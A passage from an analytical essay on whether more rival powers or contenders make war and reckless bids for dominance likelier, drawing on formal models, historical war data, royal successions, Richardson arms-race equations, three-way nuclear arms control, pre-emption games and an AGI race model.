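Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, model any number of countries whose strength changes over time, partly at random and partly depending on how much they consume. Every country knows how strong the others are. If the countries care enough about the future, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to the rest of the system. For less patient countries, peace is easier to maintain if they are equally strong, or if something preserves existing inequalities. Changing the number of countries has no consistent effect.

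This result is a problem for the view that extra rivals automatically bring restraint. It comes from a model rather than from historical evidence, but the model includes much of what simpler ones leave out. The importance of preserving an existing balance also fits Copeland's emphasis on decline. A country that is strong today has reason to fight if it doubts that any settlement will survive its decline.

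Other models differ on whether a third actor causes war even when strengths stay fixed. Two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises should always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war, because fighting destroys some of what they could have divided. *More Dangerous Than Dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that this may not hold for three states.

A simple calculation shows how two states could gain by combining against a third. Three states divide 100 units, and any two of them can seize everything through a war that destroys d units. A pair gains by attacking unless it already holds at least 100 − d. Each state belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' holdings always add up to 200. If war destroys less than a third of the total, the three pairs cannot all hold enough, and some pair would gain by attacking however the units are divided. That pair might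 still hold back if it foresees that the victors would then face each other alone.

Krainin, in *Multilateral War Bargaining*, finds instead that three players always avoid war in a model with full information and no changes over time. The threat of war still shapes their alliances. A strong ally makes a threat more effective but demands a larger share of what the alliance gains, so a state facing a bid for dominance may not want the most powerful partner available. Wagner (1994) made an earlier attempt to settle such disputes in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*. He argues that one can show that equal power favours peace, that unequal power does, or that neither does, each from some plausible set of premises.

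### When balancing fails

Rivals may leave opposing the bidder to one another, as the European powers did in the 1930s. To see how the number of rivals affects this temptation, suppose the bidder has a strength of 40 and the rivals have a combined strength of 60, divided equally among however many there are. Each rival expects each of the others to join the alliance with probability 0.8, and the alliance needs a strength of more than 40 to win.

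| Rivals | Number that must join | Chance that enough join | Chance that one rival's choice decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 80% |
| 6 | 5 | 66% | 41% |
| 12 | 9 | 79% | 22% |

Dividing the opposition does little harm by itself, since twelve rivals together are about as likely to stop the bidder as one. But each rival has less reason to join when there are more of them. If resisting is half as bad for a rival as living under the victor, joining is worthwhile for one rival or for each of two, but not for each of six or twelve. Six rivals that each joined with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8 would stop the bidder only 23 percent of the time.

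Rivals willing to combine may also be too slow. In Wagner's game, how much a victim keeps depends on how fast an attacker can absorb its resources and how long other states need to redirect theirs. Suppose the state with 40 seizes 5 units a month from the state with 25. If the other two combine after one month, they have 55 against 45 and can stop it. If they need three months, the attacker has 55 and they have 45. A secret bid has the same effect as a slow response, because rivals can't respond until they notice it. An actor could also outgrow its rivals without any conquest, for example if AI progress let it pull far ahead within months.

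Finally, the rivals' combined strength may be less than the sum of their individual strengths. If poor coordination wastes a third of their effort, allies with a nominal strength of 60 can only match a bidder with 40. Some contests also depend on the best single effort rather than the total, as when the first laboratory to finish a weapon can disarm everyone else. If the laboratories cannot usefully pool their work, rivals with strengths of 35 and 25 are together only as strong as the one with 35, and a bidder that can outpace the strongest rival can outpace them all, however many there are.

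## What the record of wars and power struggles shows

Theorists disagree about whether more great powers mean more war, so since the 1960s political scientists have looked for an answer in the historical record. Many use data from the Correlates of War Project, which lists the wars fought since 1816 and estimates each state's capability from its population, industry and armed forces.

### Equality among the great powers since 1815

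In a 1972 study, Singer, Bremer and Stuckey compared the great powers' capabilities, measured at five-year intervals from 1820 to 1965, with the amount of warfare, measured in nation-months (one state at war for one month). When the powers were more equal, there was less war in the nineteenth century but more in the twentieth.

Their measure of inequality was a concentration index, the standard deviation of the powers' shares of total capability divided by its highest possible value for that number of powers. It runs from 0, when all are equal, to 1, when one power has everything. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) adds a simpler measure, the share held by the two strongest powers. The two measures have a correlation of 0.90, but neither is a count of great powers, as four invented systems show.

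| Shares of five powers (%) | Concentration index | Share of the top two |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 40% |
| 28, 24, 16, 16, 16 | 0.13 | 52% |
| 40, 40, and three with about 7 | 0.41 | 80% |
| 50, and four with 12.5 | 0.38 | 62.5% |

The last two systems have similar scores, although one has two evenly matched leading states and the other has a single state that could almost defeat all the others combined.

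Wayman compared measurements of the great powers' capabilities with the wars of the following five years. There were between four and eight great powers at any time. He called a system bipolar in power when the two strongest states held more than half of the total capability, and multipolar otherwise. Multipolar years made up 34 percent of the period and had 27 percent of the wars. Wars were about 28 percent less frequent in those years, a difference that could be due to chance, but they were usually much larger. Three-quarters of the wars that began in multipolar years, including both world wars, were of high magnitude, while three-quarters of those that began in bipolar years were of low magnitude. The pattern weakens somewhat with other cut-offs but doesn't disappear.

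This fits Waltz's argument that a superpower can withstand an ally's defeat. However, Wayman's threshold for bipolarity is so low that five nearly equal powers can meet it, as the second row of the table shows. About 100 of the 150 years he studied count as bipolar, but only about 20 of those were during the Cold War. His result is better evidence about great powers of unequal strength than about a world with two superpowers.

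Wayman also separated the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. In the early 1970s, for example, Europe still had two dominant powers, but the blocs around them had loosened. The two measures were almost unrelated over the whole period, with a correlation of 0.01. A shift towards more independent blocs was followed by less war in the twentieth century, with a correlation of −0.56 between the changes, but by more war in the nineteenth. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century might have led states both to leave their blocs, to keep their options open, and to go to war, but he did not test this.

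An earlier study by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found the opposite for the twentieth century. More war followed when there were more possible pairings between blocs (a correlation of 0.32), and the link was stronger for increases in the number of pairings (0.52). Wayman attributes the disagreement between the findings partly to which states each study counted. Bueno de Mesquita included every state, so in 1960 a small cluster of Finland and Mongolia counted as much as NATO and raised the number of pairings from 45 to 55. Ostrom and Aldrich (1978) instead counted only blocs with at least one great power, plus the great powers that stood alone. Wayman says their results support the theorist George Liska's older view that the number of independent actors alone may not matter very much.

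Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent when capability was moderately concentrated and less frequent when it was either spread evenly or highly concentrated. Others had looked for a linear relationship. He also split concentration into the number of great powers and the inequality among them, and found that the effect of each depends on the level of the other. If so, the effect of adding a great power depends on how unequal the powers already are.

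If war is most frequent at a middle level of concentration, that could explain why Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found concentration dangerous in one century and safe in another, provided the two centuries fell on different sides of the peak. The curve doesn't show that equality is safe, because Mansfield measured the frequency of war, counting each world war once, like any minor campaign. By Wayman's measures, concentration was lowest around 1900 and just before the Second World War.

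### Longer periods and older systems

The Correlates of War data contain only one bipolar system in the ordinary sense. Thompson (1986), in *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare*, classified the 490 years from 1494 by how concentrated power was. War between global powers was least likely in years when one state was dominant or nearly so, slightly more likely in bipolar years and much more likely in multipolar ones. When he divided the record into shorter periods, however, bipolarity was sometimes as dangerous as multipolarity.

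In *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War* (1991), Hopf objected that Waltz relied on three cases, the Cold War and the multipolar systems before each world war, and neglected other explanations of why they differed. Hopf studied Europe between 1495 and 1559, which changed from a multipolar to a bipolar system long before nuclear weapons existed. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) gives 1521 as his dividing date. If Waltz were right that bipolar systems are more stable, wars should have become rarer after 1521, but Hopf found that the level of instability hardly changed.

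Hopf thinks the balance between attack and defence explains this better. He includes in that balance military technology, leaders' beliefs about strategy, and how cumulative power is, meaning how easily a conqueror can turn captured resources into strength for the next conquest. This last factor matters especially for decisive power, because a state that gains strength from each victory can hope to turn a small lead into one that nobody can resist. Even a string of victories may not produce a contender if holding a conquered province uses up as many resources as it provides.

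Hopf compares one region before and after a single change, so his result can show that bipolarity doesn't always bring peace, but not how often it does. In an exchange published as *Polarity and International Stability* (Midlarsky and Hopf, 1993), Midlarsky offered another explanation, arguing that whether polarity affects war depends on how scarce the resources that states want are. He thought this could account for the sixteenth century as well as for the conflicts among several powers early in the seventeenth and twentieth centuries. Hopf replied that the idea needed more development but might be compatible with his own.

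*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024), the most recent of these tests, focuses on systems with exactly three great powers. It counts central wars, which are high-intensity wars that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one. Its three cases are the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great's empire (281–202 BC), China's Three Kingdoms (AD 214–264) and China again in the sixth century. Together they had nine central wars in 174 years. Motin compares this with figures for other systems and gives alternative figures from a larger dataset.

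| Great powers | Years per central war | Years per central war, larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 31 |
| 3 | 19 | not given |
| 4 or more | 39 | 85 |

Two powers are either about as dangerous as several or nearly three times as dangerous, depending on the data used. Neither result supports Waltz. The figure of 39 years comes from ten wars in Europe between 1556 and 1945, which Jack Levy identified in 1985, so it describes only one system.

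The high rate of war among three powers is also less certain than it looks. There were only nineteen wars, nine of them in the three-power systems, so luck could matter. If three-power systems and Europe after 1556 had the same underlying rate, chance would give the three-power systems at least nine of the nineteen about one time in ten. Motin notes that fighting in the Three Kingdoms was almost continuous and could count as one large conflict instead of three wars, which would lengthen the average interval between wars from 19 years to 25.

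If Motin is right, his finding counts against Wagner's conclusion that three is the most stable number of states. Motin found that the two weaker states tended to cooperate against the strongest, but when one of the three began to collapse, the others hurried to take what they could. Egypt was the strongest of the successor kingdoms until a rebellion broke out in 207 BC and its king died in 204. Late in 203 the other two, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, secretly agreed to divide Egypt's territory. Wagner's argument assumes that a state loses strength only to its rivals, but a sudden internal collapse leaves each neighbour afraid that the other will seize everything first.

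The second strongest state started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two and the weakest started none. Motin argues that the second strongest could hope to dominate the system by destroying the strongest, and could count on the weakest not to help its rival. The weakest would be at the mercy of whichever state survived. A system with three great powers may therefore have had only two contenders, and the state most willing to act was the one with the most to gain from a single victory.

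One of those bids succeeded completely. In the mid-sixth century, Northern Zhou had about 7 million people and its main rival, Northern Qi, had about 20 million. Zhou reformed its army while poor leadership weakened Qi. A probing attack in 575 failed, but Zhou attacked again in 576 and conquered all of Qi by 577. The Sui dynasty, which took over the Zhou state, soon used the combined resources to destroy the last of the three states and reunify China. Power was cumulative in Hopf's sense, and one bold campaign was enough to give the weaker side decisive power.

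### Struggles for the throne

Succession in monarchies shows what happens when more people can try for supreme power more directly than wars between states do. Whoever held the throne could command most of a country's resources, and the rules of inheritance affected how many people had a real chance of gaining the throne. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes successions in Europe between 1000 and 1800 as violent moments that brought civil and international wars. The insecurity ended only when a new monarch was firmly on the throne.

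Under primogeniture, the eldest child, usually the eldest son, inherits. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) argues that this solves a dilemma for the ruler. Without a successor, nobles have little reason to stay loyal, because a dead king cannot reward them. But an appointed successor has the means and motive to overthrow the king, whereas an eldest son can wait to inherit. The 2012 working paper of the same name adds that a crown prince is an obvious person for the elite to unite behind, which helps them avoid a damaging power struggle.

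Suppose a king has four sons and no rule decides who succeeds him. If all of them wait for his death, each has a 25 percent chance of the throne. If moving first gives a son a 40 percent chance, every son has a reason to move first. Suppose instead that primogeniture gives the eldest a 90 percent chance if he waits. He would lose by rebelling, but his brothers can expect even less from waiting than before. Primogeniture restrains them only if the nobles rally to the heir, so that a younger brother's revolt would almost certainly fail. It then reduces the number of contenders, even though just as many people want to be king.

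This work later grew into a book. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises the book's results for 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800. Monarchies with primogeniture had fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and depositions, longer reigns and longer-lived dynasties. Elective monarchy and inheritance by brothers had the advantage of tending to produce adult rulers who were readier for battle.

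These results are consistent with the view that more contenders mean more reckless bids, but they don't isolate the effect of numbers. Primogeniture also made the winner predictable, made the heir younger and gave nobles a future ruler to be loyal to. Any of these could have kept the peace even if the number of claimants had stayed the same. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a king strong enough to impose a new rule of inheritance on his nobles was presumably already harder to depose.

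Evidence on royal families also counts against a simple link between the number of possible claimants and the danger to a ruler. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) studied 27 European monarchies from 1000 to 1799 and found that relatives made a monarch's deposition less likely. Female relatives reduced threats from both inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly reduced threats from outsiders and the risk of civil war. A king's brother could claim the throne, but he also stood to lose his position if another family took it, so extra claimants who share an interest in the existing order may protect it.

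Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, widened the comparison to more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800. Other scholars had argued that Europe's political institutions made its rulers unusually secure. Wang denies that European rulers were unusually secure, and uses norms of marriage and inheritance to explain how long rulers survived. If Chinese rulers were comparably secure, European primogeniture was at most one way to achieve that security.

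### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded their removal. After thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

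The end of the Cuban missile crisis supports Waltz's claim that two superpowers learn caution. Kennedy rejected an immediate air strike, and each leader knew exactly whom he had to bargain with. But the beginning of the crisis counts against the claim. The United States had a large lead in long-range missiles, and placing shorter-range ones in Cuba was a quick way for the Soviet Union to narrow the gap. Khrushchev took a large risk against the one rival that mattered most, and he did so without being misled by complicated alliances. People in dozens of countries that had no say shared the risk.

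Sending the missiles to Cuba was reckless if Khrushchev knew he was running a real chance of war, but a mistake if he assumed the Americans would accept them quietly. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war describes the danger once the crisis had begun, so it doesn't establish what Khrushchev thought when he sent the missiles.

Kennedy and Khrushchev did not fully control the Cuban missile crisis, and more than two people could have started a war between the two great powers. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded.

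The Cuban missile crisis does not add to the count of wars in datasets such as Wayman's, which runs to 1965. Yet if the chance of war was one in three, the low end of Kennedy's estimate, the peace was partly luck. A bipolar system would avoid war two times out of three if it faced one such crisis, but only about 30 percent of the time if it faced three. Researchers who count only wars would rate a system that got through three such crises without war as highly as one in which nobody had taken a risk.

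The opposite error also occurs. Motin's definition of a central war disregards how the war began and what the states first intended, because such wars often grow out of limited disputes. It therefore counts a deliberate bid for domination the same as a blunder that escalated. Neither kind of record directly shows how often leaders chose gambles that were good for them but bad for everyone taken together.

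### Few cases and tangled causes

There are few independent systems to compare. Wayman's period contains about 30 readings, but each covers mostly the same great powers, with the same quarrels, as the one before. His measure of alliances has a correlation of 0.52 with its own value five years earlier. More readings from the same years would therefore add little information. A separate system, such as ancient China, adds more, but it differs from modern Europe in almost every other way.

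Wars also change the number of great powers. The Second World War removed Germany, Japan and Italy from the top rank and left Britain and France much weaker, which is largely how the world became bipolar. Comparing the two systems therefore counts the war against multipolarity and the quiet that followed in favour of bipolarity, even if exhaustion caused much of that quiet. Motin's cases have the same problem, since conquest ended both of his Chinese systems.

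Long-term trends make the comparison even harder. *War and Peace* (Levy, 2017) describes a steady decline in the frequency of great-power war over the past five centuries and a steady rise in its severity. A type of system that was common late in this period will therefore tend to have rarer and bloodier wars, whether or not the number of powers affected them.

Older bipolar systems offer the best way to separate the effect of having two great powers from the effect of nuclear weapons. Motin's rate of one central war every 35 years draws on about 1,000 years of bipolar history, nearly all of it before nuclear weapons. If wars came at random at that rate, a bipolar system would have about a 28 percent chance of going 45 years without one. Nuclear weapons are therefore not needed to explain the long peace between the superpowers. That peace is also weak evidence that bipolarity had become safer.

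The record gives some support to the claim that wars are more likely to become very large when several powers are roughly equal, but not to the broader claim that two great powers are more peaceful than several. Wayman's results and Thompson's totals both support the narrower claim, though the Stimson Center reads the academic literature differently and concludes that the additional wars of multipolar periods are mostly civil wars and small conflicts. Hopf's emphasis on how advantageous it is to attack has passed fewer tests, but it explains a case that the number of powers cannot. For contenders, the evidence from monarchies suggests that a predictable winner reduces challenges. It leaves open whether more claimants would be dangerous if everyone still knew which of them would win.

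## Arms races and the fear of moving second

Rivals usually arm against one another for years before any of them takes bold action. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote the best-known mathematical model of how this happens. In his model, states only react to one another's weapons, with no prize to win and no surprise attacks. Even so, adding states can turn an arms race that would have levelled off into one that keeps escalating.

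### Richardson's model with more than two states

In Richardson's model, a state arms in response to its rivals' weapons, slows down as its own weapons become a burden, and arms at a constant extra rate because of its grievances. For each of n equal states, the yearly change in arms is

k × (the rivals' total) − a × (its own level) + g

where k measures the reaction to rivals, a the burden and g the grievance. When all the states have the same level, the rivals' total is n − 1 times that level, and the change is zero at g / (a − k(n − 1)). The race settles there only if k(n − 1) is below a. Each additional state adds k to the pressure to arm, while the burden per weapon stays the same. With a = 1, k = 0.3 and g = 1, the results are as follows.

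| States | k(n − 1) | Settled level of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 1.2 | none | grows without limit |

The five states are no more hostile to one another than the two are. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that a race among three countries can be unstable even if a race between any two of them would be stable. For example, when k is 0.6, two states each settle at an arms level of 2.5, but three never settle.

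These results assume that each state reacts in full to every rival. If a state instead divides a total reaction of 0.3 among its rivals, much as Deutsch and Singer assumed it divides its attention, it settles at 1.4 however many rivals it has. If four states form two alliances and each state reacts in full, but only to the two states in the opposing alliance, they settle at 2.5 instead of 10.

Richardson also considered a model in which states respond to the gap between a rival's arms and their own. In this model, arms levels always settle, however many states there are, and in this example they settle at 1. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, he thought the model inadequate because arms races do occur.

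### What the model leaves out

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the level of spending. Five years of budgets gave him only four points, but they lay close to a straight line, as the model predicts. The slope implied that k was larger than a, so the race was unstable even with only two sides.

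Other explanations would fit the same line. Smith points out that a country's own arms industry could produce exponential growth without any reaction to a rival, as could two countries each reacting to a third. Most surveys of the later statistical work find little evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan seemed to follow such equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern ended around the time both became nuclear powers.

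Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They contain no budget limit, so when they produce unlimited growth, something outside the model, such as bankruptcy, war or an agreement, has to end the race. They also assume that states react immediately. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026), delayed reactions can produce a recurring cycle of arming, exhaustion and renewed fear. When Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues loosened the model's restrictions to allow for alliances and peacekeeping in *A critique of the Richardson equations* (2017), many of their simulations failed to converge.

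For contenders, the most important omission from Richardson's model is a lead large enough to win. The model can therefore explain why states keep arming, but not why one of them would gamble.

### Three nuclear powers

Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Three equal states cannot all meet such a standard. If each had 1,550 nuclear warheads and wanted to match the other two combined, each would want 3,100, and once they all had 3,100, each would want 6,200, and so on without limit. If each wanted only to equal the stronger of the other two, any equal level would satisfy them all.

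China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) cites expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, with about 1,700 deployed on long-range missiles and bombers, and a projection of about 1,000 for China by 2030. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute showing that China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023. If China had 1,000, the United States would need 5,000 to match Russia and China combined, and Russia would then need 6,000 to match the United States and China combined.

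Until 5 February 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, which partly explains why estimates of deployed warheads are higher than the limit. The treaty had already weakened before it ended. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits.

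President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired. President Trump turned this down and called for a new treaty that would include China. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need to start talks quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue between the two countries.

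Trump, Putin and President Xi of China first discussed nuclear weapons as a group at an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient" and says that no negotiations on limits are under way in any format. The association, which campaigns for disarmament, wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces.

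The United States, China and Russia disagree about which countries an arms treaty should include. The United States does not want a treaty without China. China says its arsenal is on a totally different scale and refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage. Russia says that if a treaty covers more countries, it should cover Britain and France.

In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare uses a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that even one extra state makes a race many times harder to stop. A pause can still be rational if some of the states would gain from restraint among themselves. Suppose a state that holds back loses 3 and each of its rivals gains 4. Two states that both hold back then gain 1 each, even if the third keeps arming. Putin proposed a pause of this kind. The American objection amounts to claiming that China's growth makes the payoffs worse than in this example.

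### Why retaliation does not require matching

A state that only wants to deter an attack needs enough weapons that those surviving the worst attack could still do unacceptable harm. It does not need to match its rivals' arsenals. If 100 surviving warheads would deter every rival, and an attack would destroy 80 percent of the force, the state needs 500 warheads, whether its rivals have 1,000 or 10,000.

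The number of rivals can still matter if it changes how much of the force would survive. Suppose a state keeps 400 missiles in fixed silos, an attacker needs two warheads to destroy each one, and two rivals have 500 warheads each. Neither rival could destroy all the silos alone, but together they could. Moving the missiles to submarines that nobody can find removes this problem without adding warheads. Governments that want only deterrence therefore don't need larger arsenals as the number of nuclear powers grows, provided their ability to retaliate is secure. A government that also plans to destroy its rivals' weapons in a war will want more warheads for each new rival, because that rival's weapons are additional targets.

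China's arsenal gives the argument some support. In 2020 China had around 200 warheads, a small fraction of the American or Russian total, and its leaders had apparently thought for a long time that this was enough. The arsenal has grown rapidly since then, which could mean that they no longer expect such a small force to survive an attack, or that they want more than deterrence.

### Pre-emption and preventive war

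Pre-emption means acting first because one expects a rival to act. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger with a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both carrying guns. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can lead to a war that neither side would have started if it had been sure the other would not attack.

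Suppose that a state loses 10 units if it is attacked first and 2 if it attacks first. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that its rival will otherwise strike is above 20 percent. The rival faces the same choice, so a rumour that one side is nervous gives the other a reason to be nervous too. If each side's weapons could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, striking first would gain little and the threshold would be much higher. Each side would also have less need to match the other's arsenal.

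Copeland describes preventive war, in which a state fights because it expects to decline. In 1995 James Fearon asked why the two sides would not make a deal instead. Part of his answer was that a rising state cannot commit to keeping a promise once it is strong enough to break it.

In a simple example, two states divide 100 units a year for eleven years. State A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but after the first year its chance falls to 0.3. The winner of a war takes all the units from then on, and each side loses 50 units by fighting.

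- If A fights now, it expects 60 percent of 1,100 minus 50, which is 610. Its rival, B, expects 390.
- If they agree to a permanent 60/40 split, A gets 660 and B gets 440, so both prefer this to war.
- After the first year, B would get 400 by keeping the agreement for the remaining ten years, but expects 70 percent of 1,000 minus 50, or 650, from a war.

B will therefore demand a new division in the second year. Even if B gives A all 100 units in the first year, it will leave A no more than 350 of the remaining 1,000. A can get at most 450 from peace and expects 610 from war, so it fights. In 2006 Robert Powell argued that this problem underlies several apparently different explanations of war. The problem arises when power will shift so far and so fast that no concession made in advance can make up for it.

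Having more rivals has mixed effects on preventive war. More states might rise, but a war against one of them weakens the attacker and leaves the others untouched. Each state may also be tempted to leave the fighting to another. These reasons to hesitate don't apply to a contender whose bold act would put it above all its rivals at once.

### The chance of being forestalled

If each rival has a 5 percent chance of gaining decisive power each year, a single rival has a 23 percent chance of doing so within five years (1 − 0.95⁵). With five rivals, the chance that at least one does so is 72 percent (1 − 0.95²⁵). An actor willing to accept a five-year delay for the sake of caution when it has one rival might find the same delay intolerable when it has five, even though each of the five is no more likely to succeed than the single rival was.

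Over one year, the chance is 19 percent with four rivals and 23 percent with five, so the fifth rival pushes it past the 20 percent threshold implied by the figures above. But attacking one of the five would only bring the chance back down to 19 percent. That reduces the expected loss by about 0.4, which doesn't justify an attack that itself causes a loss of 2. Acting first makes sense only if a single act can forestall all five rivals, as it can for an actor able to gain decisive power. More rivals therefore give contenders a stronger reason to act early than they give ordinary states.

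The calculation assumes that each extra rival has the same chance as the others and that their chances are independent. If five rivals share the talent and money that one would have had, each might have a 1 percent chance a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds within five years would be 22 percent, almost the same as with one rival. If the rivals all depend on the same scientific discovery, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that at least one succeeds will be lower than the calculated 72 percent.

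### Whether more rivals hasten the first move

The 5 percent is also fixed, whereas real rivals choose when to act and take each other's choices into account. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) models firms that each decide when to make one irreversible investment. Waiting makes the investment cheaper, but moving early brings higher profits because fewer firms share the market.

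In one of their examples, the investment costs 20,000 at the start and becomes about 21 percent cheaper every year. Profits are 440 a year for a firm alone in the market, 300 each for two firms and 150 each for three. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A firm with no rivals would invest after 11.4 years. With two firms, each wants to invest first, so they keep moving their dates earlier until investing first is no better than investing second, and the first investment comes after 10.1 years.

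Adding a third firm delays the first investment to 11.0 years. Being second is now worth much more than being third, so firms hurry to be second. That shortens the time the first firm would have the market to itself, so investing even earlier would not earn enough to cover the extra cost. In this example, the first two firms invest at the same time.

This result depends on later movers earning something. If the first mover took the whole market forever, firms would have no reason to compete for second place. Two firms would then keep choosing earlier dates until they reached 6.3 years, when investing would be worth nothing to either. Adding more firms could not push the date any earlier, because no firm would accept a loss to be first.

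| Year of the first investment | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later movers also earn profits | 11.4 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| First mover takes everything | 11.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

So adding rivals does not necessarily hasten the first move, and in both rows the whole effect comes from the second firm. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) reaches a similar conclusion for a market in which firms compete over how much to produce. Having more than two competitors does not make the first entry earlier, although every entry after the first happens earlier than would be best for society.

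The firms in these models know each other's costs and can see each other's investments, so one capable rival makes a firm hurry as much as several would. Contenders for decisive power usually have to guess which of their rivals are nearly ready, so each additional rival raises the chance that at least one is, as in the 5 percent example. Whether more contenders speed up the first move may therefore depend heavily on secrecy.

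### When a shared disaster drops out of the comparison

One might expect contenders to slow down if moving too early could destroy everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not. The model has two states that compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the intellectual work that people do. Deployment costs the first mover I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

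- moving first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- following: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Moving first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100. A state prefers moving first to following once V is above 12.5, but moving has a positive expected value for that state only above 37.5. For both states together, deployment is worthwhile only above 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region". If V is 20, for example, a state expects −14 from moving and −20 from following, so it moves, although it would get 0 if neither did. A worse disaster widens the range in which states act against their own interests, but doesn't raise the value at which they start to move. If D is 1,000, the range runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

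Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff in which both sides can retaliate. A state that holds back in such a standoff can expect to survive, so the disaster appears only in the payoff from attacking. The value at which a first strike becomes attractive therefore rises with D.

The cancellation assumes that a state loses the same amount in a disaster whether it moves first or follows, and that the chance of a disaster is the same whoever moves. If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it has an additional reason to hurry, which grows with D. It has a reason to wait if it thinks its rival's system is safer.

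Moving first must also replace the rival's risk instead of adding to it. In the gamble from the first section, each bid adds 0.1 to the chance of disaster. An actor faces the rival's 0.1 whether or not it bids, so only its own 0.1 counts against bidding.

The most demanding assumption is that the rival will certainly move if the first state doesn't. Tan defends this by treating the race as already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose model Tan discusses, look at the earlier decision whether to race and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of being first.

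D matters again when a state is unsure whether its rival will move. Suppose V is 20 and nothing happens if both states wait. If D is 100, a state should move only if it thinks its rival is more than 70 percent likely to move. If D is 1,000, that threshold rises to 97 percent. A larger disaster therefore encourages restraint unless each state is almost sure that the other will move.

Tan says that the cancellation would survive with more than two players, but does not model this case. It should survive if someone is certain to move, and adding rivals then changes nothing. If nobody is certain to move, the number of rivals matters a lot. Suppose each rival would independently move with probability 0.3 if the first state waited. With D at 100, the state should wait if it has three rivals but move if it has four. With D at 1,000, it should move only if it has at least ten. These figures assume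 each rival's probability stays at 0.3, but rivals that fear the same disaster would probably become more cautious too.

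## Why a larger field makes gambling pay when only first place counts

A contender for decisive power can improve an approach that already works, or commit all its resources to an unproven one that could achieve far more or fail completely. When only the best result wins, a larger field favours the unproven approach, because the best of many results lies far above the average.

If results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. The best of ten is on average 1.54 above it, and the best of a hundred 2.51. A contender with an exactly average result has a 1 in 2 chance of beating one rival, but only a 1 in 512 chance of beating all nine rivals in a field of ten.

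### How much ruin a gambler will accept

Suppose that all contenders' results have the same average and a standard deviation of 1. One contender then switches to a riskier method with the same average and a standard deviation of s. Against a single rival its chance of winning stays at 50 percent, because unusually good and unusually bad results are equally likely. Against several rivals it would probably have lost anyway, so extra bad results cost it little and extra good ones help a lot. For three contenders, the gambler's chance is

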